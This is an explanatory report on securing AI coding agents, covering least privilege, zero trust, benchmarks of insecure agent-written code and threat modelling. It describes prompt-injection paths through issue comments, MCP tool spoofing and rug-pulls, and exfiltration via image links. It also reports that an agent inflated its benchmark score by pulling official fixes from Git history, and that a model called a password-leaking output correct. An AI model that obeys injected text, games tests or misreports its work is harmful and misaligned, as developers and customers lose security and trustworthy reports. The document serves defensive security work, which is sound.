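# Securing AI-assisted software development: secure coding, threat modelling, least privilege and zero trust

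## What AI coding agents do, and what secure coding, least privilege and zero trust mean

An AI coding agent is a language model that plans a software task and carries it out by editing files, running commands and calling tools. Current examples are Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's cloud agent. Earlier coding assistants only suggested the next few lines, while an agent takes a request such as "fix issue 123" and returns a finished change. It needs access to do this, and often gets all the access its user has. Many developers also switch on automatic approval, so the agent uses that access with very little oversight, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

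Most of the ideas for dealing with this are older than the agents. Secure coding keeps known kinds of flaw out of software. Least privilege, a principle from the 1970s, gives a program only the access its present task needs. Zero trust, a more recent design for company networks, checks each request against identity and policy, wherever it comes from. All three apply to agents, but least privilege and zero trust fit less well because they were designed mostly for programs with a fixed purpose and people with a known identity.

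### One request, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

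Appending matters for security because everything the agent reads, including source files, error messages and strangers' bug reports, ends up in the same prompt as the user's instructions. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the label only guides the model and cannot enforce that weighting.

Suppose a developer starts an agent in a project folder on a laptop and asks it to fix issue 123, a report that the order search crashes for a customer named O'Brien. The work might go like this:

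| Step | What the agent does | Access it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Fetches the report and its comments | Network, the developer's GitHub login |
| Read the repository | Searches the code, loads a rules file such as AGENTS.md | Every file in the project folder, including any stray file of passwords |
| Plan | Works out which function to change | The model provider's service, which receives the code in the prompt |
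| Edit | Rewrites the search function, adds a test | Write access to the project, including build scripts and existing tests |
| Run commands | Starts the program to reproduce the crash | Any command the developer could run |
| Install a package | Downloads a library, which may run its own install script | Network, and the right to execute outside code |
| Test | Runs the test suite and revises until it passes | Command execution, test database credentials |
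| Open a pull request | Pushes a branch and proposes merging it | The developer's right to write to the shared repository |

In nearly every row, the agent has more access than the job needs. Fixing one function requires a few files and one test command, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an agent that can run anything its user could run from the command line. The user can limit this access. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, the starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Claude Code also copies each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. It makes no such copy of a remote database or a live deployment, so the user can't undo mistakes there in the same way.

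Some coding agents run remotely. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that researches the repository, edits a branch and runs tests in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers. The agent cannot reach the developer's laptop, with its keys and unrelated projects, but it still needs to read the code and push a change.

### Product risk and process risk

Fixing issue 123 carries two kinds of risk. Product risk is the chance that the repaired search function ships to customers with a security flaw. Process risk is the chance that the agent does damage during the repair by deleting data, leaking a key or installing a malicious package.

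Product risk can arise even if no attacker is involved when the code is written. In the threat model of *PRECEPT* (2026), a study of how coding agents can learn from their security failures, the agent makes an error during an ordinary task, and an attacker later exploits it through the inputs of the deployed software. Such errors can come from the surrounding code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents the same tasks beside secure and insecure existing code, and found that leading agents carried flaws over from the insecure code into their own.

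GitHub lists the risks of its cloud agent, with a countermeasure for each. To catch vulnerable code, it runs CodeQL, a program that analyses source code for security flaws. It also checks new dependencies against a database of known problems and scans for passwords left in the code. To limit harm by the agent itself, GitHub lets it push to only one branch, stops it from running Git commands directly, restricts its internet access and requires a human to review and merge its work.

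Neither set of practices can replace the other. An agent in a perfect sandbox can still submit code with an SQL injection flaw, because the sandbox has to let its pull requests out. A scanner may find nothing wrong with a code change even though the agent that wrote it has sent the developer's cloud keys to an outsider.

Some attacks affect both the developer's machine and the product. For example, a malicious package can run on the machine during installation and then become part of the product. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) notes that an agent may also generate malicious code and execute it almost at once. In such a case, review before merging protects the customer, but it happens after the code has run on the developer's machine.

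### Secure coding and the catalogue of flaws

Secure coding means using established practices, such as parameterised queries and access checks, to keep known kinds of flaw out of software. The standard catalogue of those flaws is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list that numbers each kind of weakness. MITRE's *CWE-89* is the entry for SQL injection, where a program lets outside input alter the commands it sends to a database in the language SQL. Each entry describes a type of mistake, and a particular instance that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability.

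The crash in issue 123 could come from the first of these two Python statements:

```python
# Vulnerable: the input becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")

# Corrected: the input travels separately, as a value
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The first version pastes the customer's name between two quotation marks. The apostrophe in O'Brien closes the quotation early, so the database parses the remaining letters as SQL and the search fails. An attacker could put valid SQL after the apostrophe, and the database would run it. The corrected version puts a placeholder in the command and sends the name separately as a value, so the database never interprets the name as a command, whatever characters it contains.

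An agent could also close the issue by catching the error and showing an empty result. A test that searches for O'Brien and only looks for a crash would then pass, but the weakness would remain. Because code can pass functional tests and still be insecure, researchers test function and security separately when they measure how often agents write insecure code. Even with the corrected line, the page leaks data through a well-formed query if nothing checks that the person searching is allowed to see this customer's orders.

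### Least privilege

The classic statement of least privilege, in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. It also gives a second reason, which is that when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit because fewer hold that privilege.

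Two more of their eight design principles apply directly to agents. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions then tends to block legitimate access, which somebody reports, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been blocked, possibly for years before anyone notices.

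For issue 123, least privilege would mean allowing the agent only to read the project folder, change the search function and its tests, run the test suite and push one branch. It would not need access to email, cloud keys or the production database.

Someone has to write this list anew for each task, which is awkward. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. The app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions in advance and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent's permissions have to be worked out from a request in ordinary language. An agent told to comment on issue 745 should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. Resetting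 the agent's context and starting again is safe but throws away its work. Working out new permissions with the old context in place is risky because that context now includes text from outsiders, which could influence what the agent is allowed to do.

Many organisations avoid the difficulty by granting broad access once. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued in May 2026 jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns against this. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker who later takes over a component can keep using the old approval. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted relying on the remembered result of an earlier permission check.

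### Zero trust

Company networks long relied on a firewall to keep outsiders out, and anyone who got inside could move around fairly freely. Zero trust drops the assumption that anyone inside the network can be trusted. The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards agency NIST. It calls the space behind any checkpoint an "implicit trust zone" and gives the example of an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed security and is considered trusted. Zero trust makes that zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to each resource that needs protection.

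Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they call an ideal that not every organisation will fully reach:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic on its own network.
3. It grants access to one resource at a time, per session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. Its policy takes current circumstances into account, such as the state of the device, the time and unusual behaviour.
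5. It monitors the security of all its equipment and trusts none of it inherently.
6. It checks identity and permission before allowing access, and keeps re-evaluating them afterwards.
7. It collects information about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve the policy.

A zero trust architecture separates decisions about access from their enforcement. A request for a resource first reaches a policy enforcement point, which can open or close the connection. The enforcement point passes the request to a policy decision point, which has two parts. A policy engine decides whether to grant access based on the requester's identity, the condition of the device and the organisation's rules, and a policy administrator sends the resulting instruction to the enforcement point. The enforcement point then monitors the connection and can cut it off. This lets an organisation manage its rules in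 one place and enforce them next to each resource. In a coding agent, the model should be treated as the requester. An enforcement gate sits between the model's tool calls and the resources they would affect, and applies fixed rules regardless of the model's reasoning.

Rose and colleagues were responding to remote workers, personal devices and cloud services. They considered access requests from programs as well as people, but the main danger was an intruder using someone else's account. Zero trust limits how far such an intruder gets, but the intruder can still use anything the account is allowed to access. They point out that someone with the credentials and laptop of a human resources employee may still read the employee database. In a short passage on software agents that administer networks, they also note that an attacker might trick such an agent into doing what the attacker had no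 right to do.

Hijacking has become a central problem with coding agents. An agent can prove its identity and still stray from its task because something it read has hijacked it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which presents a zero-trust system for agents on supercomputers, calls checks on identity and context "necessary but insufficient".

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that an AI agent reads and treats as an instruction, even though it didn't come from the user. In OWASP's example, an attacker opens an issue with hidden instructions in it, which requires only the ability to file a bug report. When a developer asks the agent to fix that issue, the agent follows the attacker's instructions as well as the developer's.

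In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks that prompt injection's obvious resemblance to SQL injection misleads people. The placeholder in the corrected code works because a database treats commands and values differently. A language model doesn't make that distinction, and predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside material as data and training models to prefer the user's instructions, but David C doubts that anything will prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

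An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it finds. A bug report normally includes instructions for reproducing the crash, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that tool documentation has to change an agent's behaviour to be useful. Helpful instructions differ from hostile ones in their source and in how far they shift the task, but agents have poor information about the source.

The damage comes from combining such text with the developer's access. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the term with the example of a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's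 billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. His remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a token for their output file, so a user without a token for the billing file could not direct output there. A coding agent also acts for more than one party, but their requests reach it combined in a single prompt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists further differences from Hardy's case: the model's decisions are probabilistic, authority may pass through several agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit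 call. David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy, and that designers should limit what a confused one can do.

Security therefore depends mainly on rules enforced outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a guard that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets through 1%, which an attacker can search for. *aiAuthZ* (2026) goes further and argues that the decision to allow an action must be made in a separate trust domain, out of reach of anything the attacker can influence through the model. In the issue 123 example, a gate that checked only identity would approve an upload of the developer's keys, because the agent is working for the developer. A gate that allowed only the actions listed for this task (push to one branch, contact only the package registry) would block the upload.

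The same gate would allow an edit to the search function, because that is the agent's task. If the agent follows an instruction in the hidden text to remove an access check there, it stays within its permissions, and the attack ends up in the pull request, where only examining the code can catch it.

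## How often AI-written code is insecure when nobody asks for security

Coding agents usually write code that works, but when a task has security risks that nobody mentions, the code usually contains a security flaw. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 450 programming tasks that didn't mention security. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, completed 91.1% of the tasks, but only 25.1% of its answers both worked and were secure. In other benchmarks, that share ranges from under 20% to almost 90%, largely because their tasks and scoring methods differ.

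### How a benchmark decides that code is vulnerable

A security benchmark sets tasks in which a particular flaw is likely, then checks the resulting code for that flaw. The easiest way to check is with a static scanner such as CodeQL, which compares the code with known patterns without running it. Some benchmarks use a second language model to judge the code. Others run the program and attack it, for example by requesting a file outside the permitted folder and checking whether the program returns it. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, describes a gradual move from scanners to attacks, although most benchmarks still use static checks on short pieces of code.

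A successful attack is the best evidence that code is insecure, because it shows that someone can exploit the flaw. A scanner can flag safe code or miss a flaw for which it has no pattern. A failed attack proves less than a successful one because it rules out only the attacks that were tried, so benchmarks that test code by attacking it tend to overstate how secure the code is.

The tests can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues took many of their vulnerabilities from an existing collection and found that its tests often searched the source code for words from the official fix. An agent could pass some of these tests by adding a comment. Compagna (2026), in *Agent Security League*, found the opposite fault in a test for Jinja, a Python library for web page templates. The test required the error message "Spaces are not allowed", so it failed an agent that blocked the attack but worded the message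 differently.

Even with good tests, a security score means little on its own, because a program that does nothing passes every security test. Patir and colleagues give a subtler example. They asked a model to criticise and improve its own code in a task that required running the command `ls -l`. The model avoided the risk of command injection by listing the folder another way, so the program no longer did what the task required. The better measure is the functional-and-secure rate, the share of tasks in which the code passes both the functional tests and the security tests.

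### LSCBench: 150 vulnerabilities, 450 tasks

The Last Secure Code Benchmark, or LSCBench, covers seven programming languages and 24 CWE categories. Of its 150 vulnerabilities, 115 come from public records. Five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. For each vulnerability, Wu and colleagues had the flawed project, a fix, functional tests and an attack that worked before the fix and failed after it.

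They then removed code from the project at three scales and asked the agent to write it again. In a function task, the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw, typically about 94 lines. In a file task, it rewrites whole files, typically 480 lines, and in a repository task, it rewrites a large part of the project, typically about 2,500 lines. The specification describes what the code must do and contains no advice that would steer the agent toward secure or insecure code.

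The agent can build and run the project but has no access to the tests, the Git history or the internet. Access to the Git history can inflate an agent's score. In Compagna's results on a different benchmark, SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used the history to recover the official fix in 163 of 200 tasks. Its security score fell from 64% to 1.5% when those answers were removed.

Wu and colleagues also checked their tests. The official fix had to pass all of them, and the vulnerable code had to fail the security tests even with the fix pasted in as comments. The second check caught any test that only matched words in the code. Each model then had one attempt at every task, at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, and the other five models ran in Claude Code.

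| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Secures the same vulnerability in all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

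The top two are only two tasks apart, and Compagna puts the uncertainty of a single benchmark run at two to three percentage points. Kimi-K3 completed the most tasks but secured the fewest, so a model's ability to write working code is a poor guide to whether that code is secure. The last column shows that a model that avoids a flaw when it writes one function may well introduce it when it writes the whole file.

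Larger tasks were harder to complete, but the resulting code was no less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working, secure code on 20.0% of function tasks and 30.7% of repository tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the original, including its flaw, whereas an agent with more freedom designs its own checks. They audited 120 failed attempts and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory. Some of Fable 5's attempts also failed because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them.

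Every task sits at a point where the original code had a flaw, and the selection from public records favoured large fixes in large projects, so the 25.1% does not mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is vulnerable. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and specifications, which is a possible conflict of interest. The model finished third of six, and the experts reviewed every specification, so any advantage was probably small.

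### Local checks and unstated policies

The results vary far more by type of weakness than by model. These figures pool all six models:

| Family of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Works and is secure | Typical defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% | Check that a position in memory is valid before using it |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% | Keep file access inside a permitted folder |
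| Injection | 40 | 23.9% | Pass input as a value, separate from the command |
| Deserialisation | 7 | 19.0% | Stop incoming data from creating arbitrary objects |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% | Check that this user may do this |
| Input validation | 16 | 14.6% | Reject malformed or excessive input |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% | Refuse to fetch addresses that outsiders should not reach |
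| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% | Leave secrets out of the output |

In the last two families, which are small, only three of 126 attempts succeeded on server-side request forgery and one of 144 on information exposure.

Wu and colleagues explain the order by the source of each defence. Some defences are local checks that a careful programmer would write anyway. One memory-safety task, taken from the image-reading library libheif, involved following a list of references that might be empty. Five of the six models wrote code that stopped when the list ran out. Qwen3.8-Max never discussed malformed input in its working notes, but its loop was safe because it was written correctly.

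Other defences depend on an unwritten policy. LocalAI, a program for running AI models on a server, can fetch a model from an address that the user supplies. If the address starts with `file://`, the server reads from its own disk. The official fix checks that the file is inside the models folder. The specification covered how to read the file but not which files an outsider may request, and none of the six models added that check. In the attack on GPT-5.6 Sol's version, the server returned its list of user accounts.

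The information-exposure task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, needed an even smaller fix. The agent had to restore a nine-line block of settings, one of which was a password. All six models followed the convention of the neighbouring settings, which syft prints in its reports, so the password appeared in documents that syft users publish. Claude Fable 5 ran the program, saw the block in the output and reported it as correct.

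The distinction does not explain every result. SQL injection has a standard, local defence, the placeholder from the order-search example, yet the models scored only 19.4% on it. They scored 34.7% on OS command injection, which has a similar defence.

Models can often state a secure coding rule without recognizing that a task calls for it, so gaps in knowledge don't fully explain insecure code. Patir and colleagues put 6,382 questions about secure coding to four models, and every model averaged above 86% on each of three rule catalogues. Yet one of the four, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, produced a working and secure web application in only 34.2% of attempts. A general reminder to write secure code raised most models' LSCBench scores, but scores for server-side request forgery and information exposure remained among the lowest.

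### A working importer with an unsafe parser

In one file task, an agent tested its work thoroughly but still missed the flaw. The project is a Java platform that stores configuration settings, exports them as a ZIP archive of YAML files (a common text format for settings), and can import such an archive again. The agent had to rewrite the class that handles export and import. The specification said that each file "is parsed as YAML into a mapping" and left the choice of parser settings to the agent.

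Kimi-K3 read the specification and eleven related files, then wrote a 207-line class. When the usual build tool failed because there was no network connection, it compiled the project another way. It wrote its own tests and found that a corrupt archive would be reported as a successful import even though nothing had been imported. It fixed that, extended the tests to 33 checks and submitted the class once they all passed. The code also passed all 14 hidden functional tests.

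The flaw was in how it called the parser:

```java
// Vulnerable: a tag in the file can create any Java object
new Yaml().load(text);

// Corrected: the parser accepts only plain data
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text);
```

YAML tags can name a type of object, and by default this parser creates whatever object a tag names. The hidden attack uploaded an archive in which one entry carried the tag `!!java.io.FileWriter` and a file name. Creating that object creates the file, so an outsider could write to the server's disk by importing the archive as settings. Another entry made the server contact an outside address. All four attacks succeeded.

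Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same call and failed the same tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version. Both versions passed the same functional tests, so a user who looked only at those results could not have told them apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted code that did not compile. Kimi-K3's 33 checks included damaged files but no malicious ones.

### What the models secure between them

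The six models together secured 198 of LSCBench's 450 tasks (44.0%), counting every task that at least one model secured, and none secured the other 252. Claude Fable 5 alone secured 113. All six models secured 19 of the tasks, and another 62 were each secured by only one model. Wu and colleagues conclude that a second model reviewing the first model's code would catch more flaws than either alone.

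The 44.0% is a ceiling, because it counts a task as solved if any model succeeds. A team would still have to work out which of the six answers was secure. Part of the gain may come from having six attempts instead of one, though a small experiment suggests that repeating the same model adds little. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes five runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on each of 48 tasks. The share of tasks with functional and secure code was 86.7% for a single run and 87.5% when one success in five runs was enough, and six tasks came out insecure in every run.

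Compagna found a similar pattern with 13 combinations of agent and model. At least one combination secured 33.0% of the tasks, while the best single combination secured 17.3%. So the models fail on partly different tasks, but on both benchmarks more than half the tasks were not secured by any model.

### Other benchmarks and newer models

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave agents the same tasks in which developers had introduced security flaws. They traced 105 memory-safety flaws in 41 C and C++ projects to the changes that introduced them. For each flaw, they restored the project to its state just before the change and gave the agent the same requirement the developer had. They tested three agents (SWE-agent, OpenHands and Aider) with five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They also tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5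 and Codex with GPT-5.

The best combination on SecureVibeBench, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 23.8%. Only 46.7% of its answers worked, and about half of those were secure. Fable 5 had a similar score on LSCBench, but 91.1% of its answers worked and little more than a quarter of those were secure. SecureVibeBench also requires that a change trigger no new warnings from the scanner Semgrep, although about half of the warnings the researchers checked were false alarms.

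Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56%, against 55% in the company's first report. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six of the models scored between 50% and 53%. According to Trent's *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (2026), the prompts contained no security guidance. Veracode sells tools for finding flaws in code, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs checking, and its summary does not explain how it detected flaws. The pass rate covers only security. Nearly all the code was syntactically correct, but such code can still fail functional tests.

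The best models have improved, although Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, took the flat average as a sign that progress had stopped. Endor Labs, another security company, has run successive models through the same set of tasks from open-source Python projects. In March 2026 the best score was 17.3%, from Codex with GPT-5.4. By September, Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reported 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The leading score had more than doubled in six months, though 57% of Fable 5.1's working answers still contained the flaw. Endor Labs tells its agents to follow security best practices, so they might do worse without that instruction.

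Veracode's average includes many weaker models, so it can hide gains among the best ones. GPT-5.5 may no longer lead, since *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in October that Claude and GPT-6 topped the leaderboard.

Another study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, gave 200 tasks to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83% to 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the intended flaw. An earlier generation of models produced working code only 44% to 61% of the time.

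### Why the percentages cannot be compared

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.7% on LSCBench and 20.1% on Endor Labs' tasks. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, its score on the same security-critical functions in C and C++ projects fell from 91.0% when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure to 42.0% when that code was insecure.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. The models Veracode tested passed 83% of its SQL injection tests, while those tested on LSCBench produced working, secure code in only 19.4% of attempts at SQL injection tasks. LSCBench's tasks are based on flaws that made it into real projects, and its tests check that the code works and include attacks on the running program. The 86.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes from another set of tasks, so it does not show that Sonnet 5.5 is three times as safe as Fable 5.

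The harness changes the result too. On Endor Labs' benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. To measure a guardrail's effect, a team has to run the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, with and without the guardrail.

### Published code, and the comparison with people

Benchmark designers deliberately choose situations where flaws are likely, so their results cannot show how common flaws are in everyday code. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, studied code that people had published on GitHub. In February 2024 they searched for files with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT", and selected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Over 90% of the files they had collected credited ChatGPT. Most of the rest credited GitHub Copilot, and a few credited Amazon CodeWhisperer or Tabnine.

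CodeQL found at least one weakness from the CWE catalogue in 12.1% of the 7,117 files that remained after further filtering. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python files from ChatGPT and Copilot, and about 9% for their JavaScript files. Many ordinary files do nothing that affects security, which helps explain why the overall rate is much lower than benchmark failure rates. A scanner would also miss many of the unstated policies that the agents failed to follow in LSCBench.

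The study has other limits. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment may more often be students or beginners than professionals. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything after the comment as AI-written, but the first flaw typically came 43 lines later, in code a person may have written. The tools predate today's agents, and the study had no matching sample of human-written code.

Earlier work does not settle the comparison with people either. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations chosen for their security risk, but they did not give the same tasks to people. Perry and colleagues compared people with and without an assistant based on OpenAI's original Codex model. Those with the assistant introduced more vulnerabilities and were more confident in their code. Sandoval and colleagues did not find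 the same harm in a similar experiment. Both experiments studied assistants that made suggestions to a programmer, which are very different from agents that plan and write the whole change.

The newer benchmarks have a different problem, which is that they leave out the cases where developers wrote secure code. Every LSCBench task began with vulnerable code from a real project, so the original code would score zero on security. Agents that score 16% to 25% beat it only because of this selection. SecureVibeBench has the same bias. Chen and colleagues also compared scanner warnings and found new ones in 4.9% of the agents' answers, or 2.6% when they used the human developer's version as the baseline. They take this as a sign that people introduce fewer problems, but it is weak evidence because so many of the warnings are false alarms.

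None of these studies shows that today's agents write less secure code than people do. A fair test would give both the same tasks and attack the resulting code in the same way. Even if agents are no worse, the number of flaws could still grow with the amount of code. Veracode estimates that AI already writes about half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted these tools.

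## Threat modelling a development setup that includes an agent

On LSCBench, the agents failed most often where the defence depended on an unwritten policy. A team writes such policies down in a threat model, which records what the team wants to protect, who could attack it and how, and what stops them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to write a threat model when they plan to deploy an agent, and to draw on current lists of agent risks such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

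The threat modelling procedure predates agents, and most of it carries over unchanged. A team lists its assets, draws the data flows, marks the trust boundaries, identifies the threats at each crossing, ranks them, chooses a countermeasure for each, and repeats the exercise when tools or permissions change. The main difference is that any text an agent reads can act as a command, so the team has to track text as carefully as it would track programs.

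In this example, issue 123, which reports that the order search crashes on O'Brien, is in a public repository, and anyone with a GitHub account can comment on it. The developer runs the agent on a laptop with automatic approval switched on. The agent has a shell, open network access and the developer's GitHub token, which also works for the company's private repositories. It connects to the company's error tracker through an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Every push to the repository starts a build pipeline, which has the keys for deploying to production.

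### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

The public code is an asset even though anyone may read it, because customers run it and an attacker could change it. The private repositories need protection against both unauthorised reading and unauthorised changes. The credentials are also assets: the GitHub token, cloud keys in the developer's home folder, a file of test-database passwords in the project folder, and the pipeline's deployment keys. People tend to forget the developer's uncommitted work, which the agent could destroy, and the record of who did what.

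Next, the team draws an arrow for every movement of data or commands. The diagram in OWASP's cheat sheet has six parties: the developer, the agent, repository content, the model provider, MCP servers and the build pipeline. A trust boundary lies wherever an arrow connects parties that the team trusts to different degrees. In the example, the crossings are these:

| Crossing | What passes | Who can influence it |
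|---|---|---|
| Developer to agent | The request, permissions and approvals | The developer |
| Repository content to agent | Issues, comments, documentation, rules files | Anyone who can comment or get a change merged |
| MCP server to agent | Tool descriptions and results, such as error reports | The server's operator, and anyone who can send it data |
| Agent to model provider and back | Code and context go out, tool requests come back | The provider, and whoever supplied its training data |
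| Agent to build pipeline | Branches, tests, build scripts | Anyone who has influenced the agent |
| Agent to laptop and internet | Shell commands, downloads, uploads | Anyone who has influenced the agent |

OWASP's diagram has no separate box for the laptop or the open internet. They should have their own row, because the keys are on the laptop and the attacker's server is on the internet.

In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance which component calls which, so the arrows in the diagram don't change. Leath and Huang (2026) point out in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that an agent's model chooses which boundaries to cross while it runs, and that its input can influence that choice. The diagram should therefore show every tool the agent could call, including those that issue 123 doesn't need. A comment on the issue can't reach the private repositories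 directly, but the agent can read both the comment and the repositories, so the diagram contains a path from a stranger's comment to the company's private code.

### STRIDE, category by category

STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist that sorts threats into six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team goes through all six at each crossing and writes down what could happen there.

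Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else. A malicious MCP server can register a tool under the same name as a legitimate one and intercept the agent's calls. An attacker can also format a fake error report to look like the error tracker's own advice.

Tampering is an unauthorised change. In the example, the agent could tamper by deleting a failing test, editing a build script or adding a line to AGENTS.md that it will read in every later session. The operator of an MCP server could also change a tool's definition after the developer has approved it, which OWASP calls a rug-pull.

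Repudiation means nobody can prove who did something. The agent pushes with the developer's token, so GitHub logs the agent's actions under the developer's name, including any that a stranger's comment caused. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker uses a trusted purchasing agent to change contracts, and the log entries look so ordinary that they delay detection. Giving the agent its own account would at least separate its actions from the developer's.

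Information disclosure covers the cloud keys, the private code and the password file. An attacker can have the agent reply with an image link that points to the attacker's server, with stolen data in its address. If the chat window fetches the image automatically, the attacker receives the data. OWASP also warns that a `.gitignore` entry keeps the password file out of Git but doesn't stop the agent from reading it from disk and sending its contents to the model provider.

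Denial of service makes a working system unusable. An agent that keeps retrying a failing build can use up the company's computing budget or block the pipeline for everyone else. An attacker can cause the same problems with input designed to consume as much computing time as possible.

Elevation of privilege means gaining rights one was never given. A stranger who is only allowed to comment on issue 123 gains access to the developer's shell through the agent. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and the attacker doesn't need a software bug.

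Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, accepts STRIDE as a starting point but objects that it leaves out attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data, and handles autonomous behaviour poorly. The security company Bishop Fox objects that threat modellers usually label each element of a diagram as a process, data store, data flow or outside actor, but an agent is all of these at once.

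The STRIDE categories produced useful threats in the example only because the team had already marked the issue as a possible source of commands in the diagram. If they had labelled that arrow "bug description", they would have identified the threat of a false bug report but missed the takeover of the shell.

### Ranking the threats and breaking their paths

The table puts the most urgent threats first.

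| Threat | Path | Damage | Measure that breaks the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys | Issue comment → agent → shell reads key files → upload | Attacker enters the company's cloud account | Keep keys out of the agent's reach and allow only listed network addresses |
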